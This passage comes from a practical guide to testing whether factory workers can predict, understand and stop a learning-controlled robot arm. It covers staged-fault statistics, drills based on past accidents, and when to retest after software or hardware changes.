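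For the foreseeability test, an observer interrupts the work at random moments, hides the lamp and the arm, and asks which housing comes next. The worker should be fitting parts as usual, because someone told to watch the arm will do better than on a normal shift. Guessing can inflate the score. If a worker knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses between two housings in the rest, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so a score of 90% would mean the worker knew only 80% of the time. Lucky guesses are rarer when the rack is full, because there are more housings to choose from. The test should also include unusual movements, such as a second attempt at a grip, more often than they normally occur.

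The comprehensibility test must include halts that look alike, where the arm might be waiting for a part, blocked by the scanner, stopped by a fault or switched off. A worker who mistakes a waiting arm for a switched-off one may reach under it when it is about to move, while the opposite mistake only wastes a little time. The pass mark therefore includes a separate requirement that no worker makes the first mistake.

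To test cancellation, the crew stages only faults that the design expects a person to stop. For example, the arm could move at 0.25 metres per second towards a foam hand 30 cm away, while the safety controller still protects real people. The arm needs part of that distance to brake, which leaves the worker 1.1 seconds to react. At full speed, the worker would have only 0.15 seconds, so the test would be pointless and the design would need an automatic stop.

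Staged faults should be rare and unannounced, although workers should know that they happen. The observer also has to count needless stops, since a worwho presses the button at every twitch would otherwise pass. A failed test should lead to a slower robot arm, more space around it or an automatic stop. If managers used the results to discipline people, workers would have good reason to prepare for the test instead of behaving normally.

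Tests on a small crew provide limited evidence that its workers can stop faults. If workers stop 59 staged faults out of 59, their employer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such faults. With ten workers and one fault each per month, this takes about six months. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but a slow worker will tend to be slow every time. An average can hide this, since a crew scores 90% if nine workers always pass and one never does. Employers should therefore examine each worker's results separately, and the design should suit the slowest person who will work there.

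### Drills and software updates

Some tasks come up too rarely to learn on the job. The crew should practise releasing the brakes and freeing a padded dummy arm from under the gripper, on every shift and with the tools at the bench. Such practice might have helped Kenji Urada's colleagues.

Another drill could recreate the accident at Ottogi SF. Two people enter the robot's area, one comes out, and a supervisor asks that person to press reset. They should refuse until the other person is outside and has removed their own lock. Contractors and temporary staff should do the drill before they work near the arm, because they are the least likely to know the routine.

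A software update can change behavior that workers have learned to predict. The arm may start taking housings in a different order or turning its gripper another way, even if the limits in the safety controller stay the same. Before installing a new version, the developer can run both versions on 1,000 recorded scenes from the bench and list the cases where they choose differently. If there are only 30, the crew can review them all. The arm can then run at reduced speed for the first few shifts, with the old version ready to reinstall.

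How much to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the learned controller | Foreseeability and comprehensibility tests, and staged faults if movements or speeds differ |
| New gripper or heavier housing | Stopping distance, contact force, staged faults |
| Rack, scanner or reset button moved | Hazard list, separation distances, all three tests |
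| New worker or contractor | All three tests and the drills for that person |
| Change to the safety controller | Everything |

Somebody also has to know when the robot's software has changed. The Centre for Work Health and Safety recommends securing the workplace against unauthorised software changes and, ideally, keeping the robot off outside networks, which is difficult if the developer delivers updates remotely. The employer can at least require that no update installs automatically and that the bench display shows the version number, so a worker arriving on Monday can see whether the software has changed since Friday.
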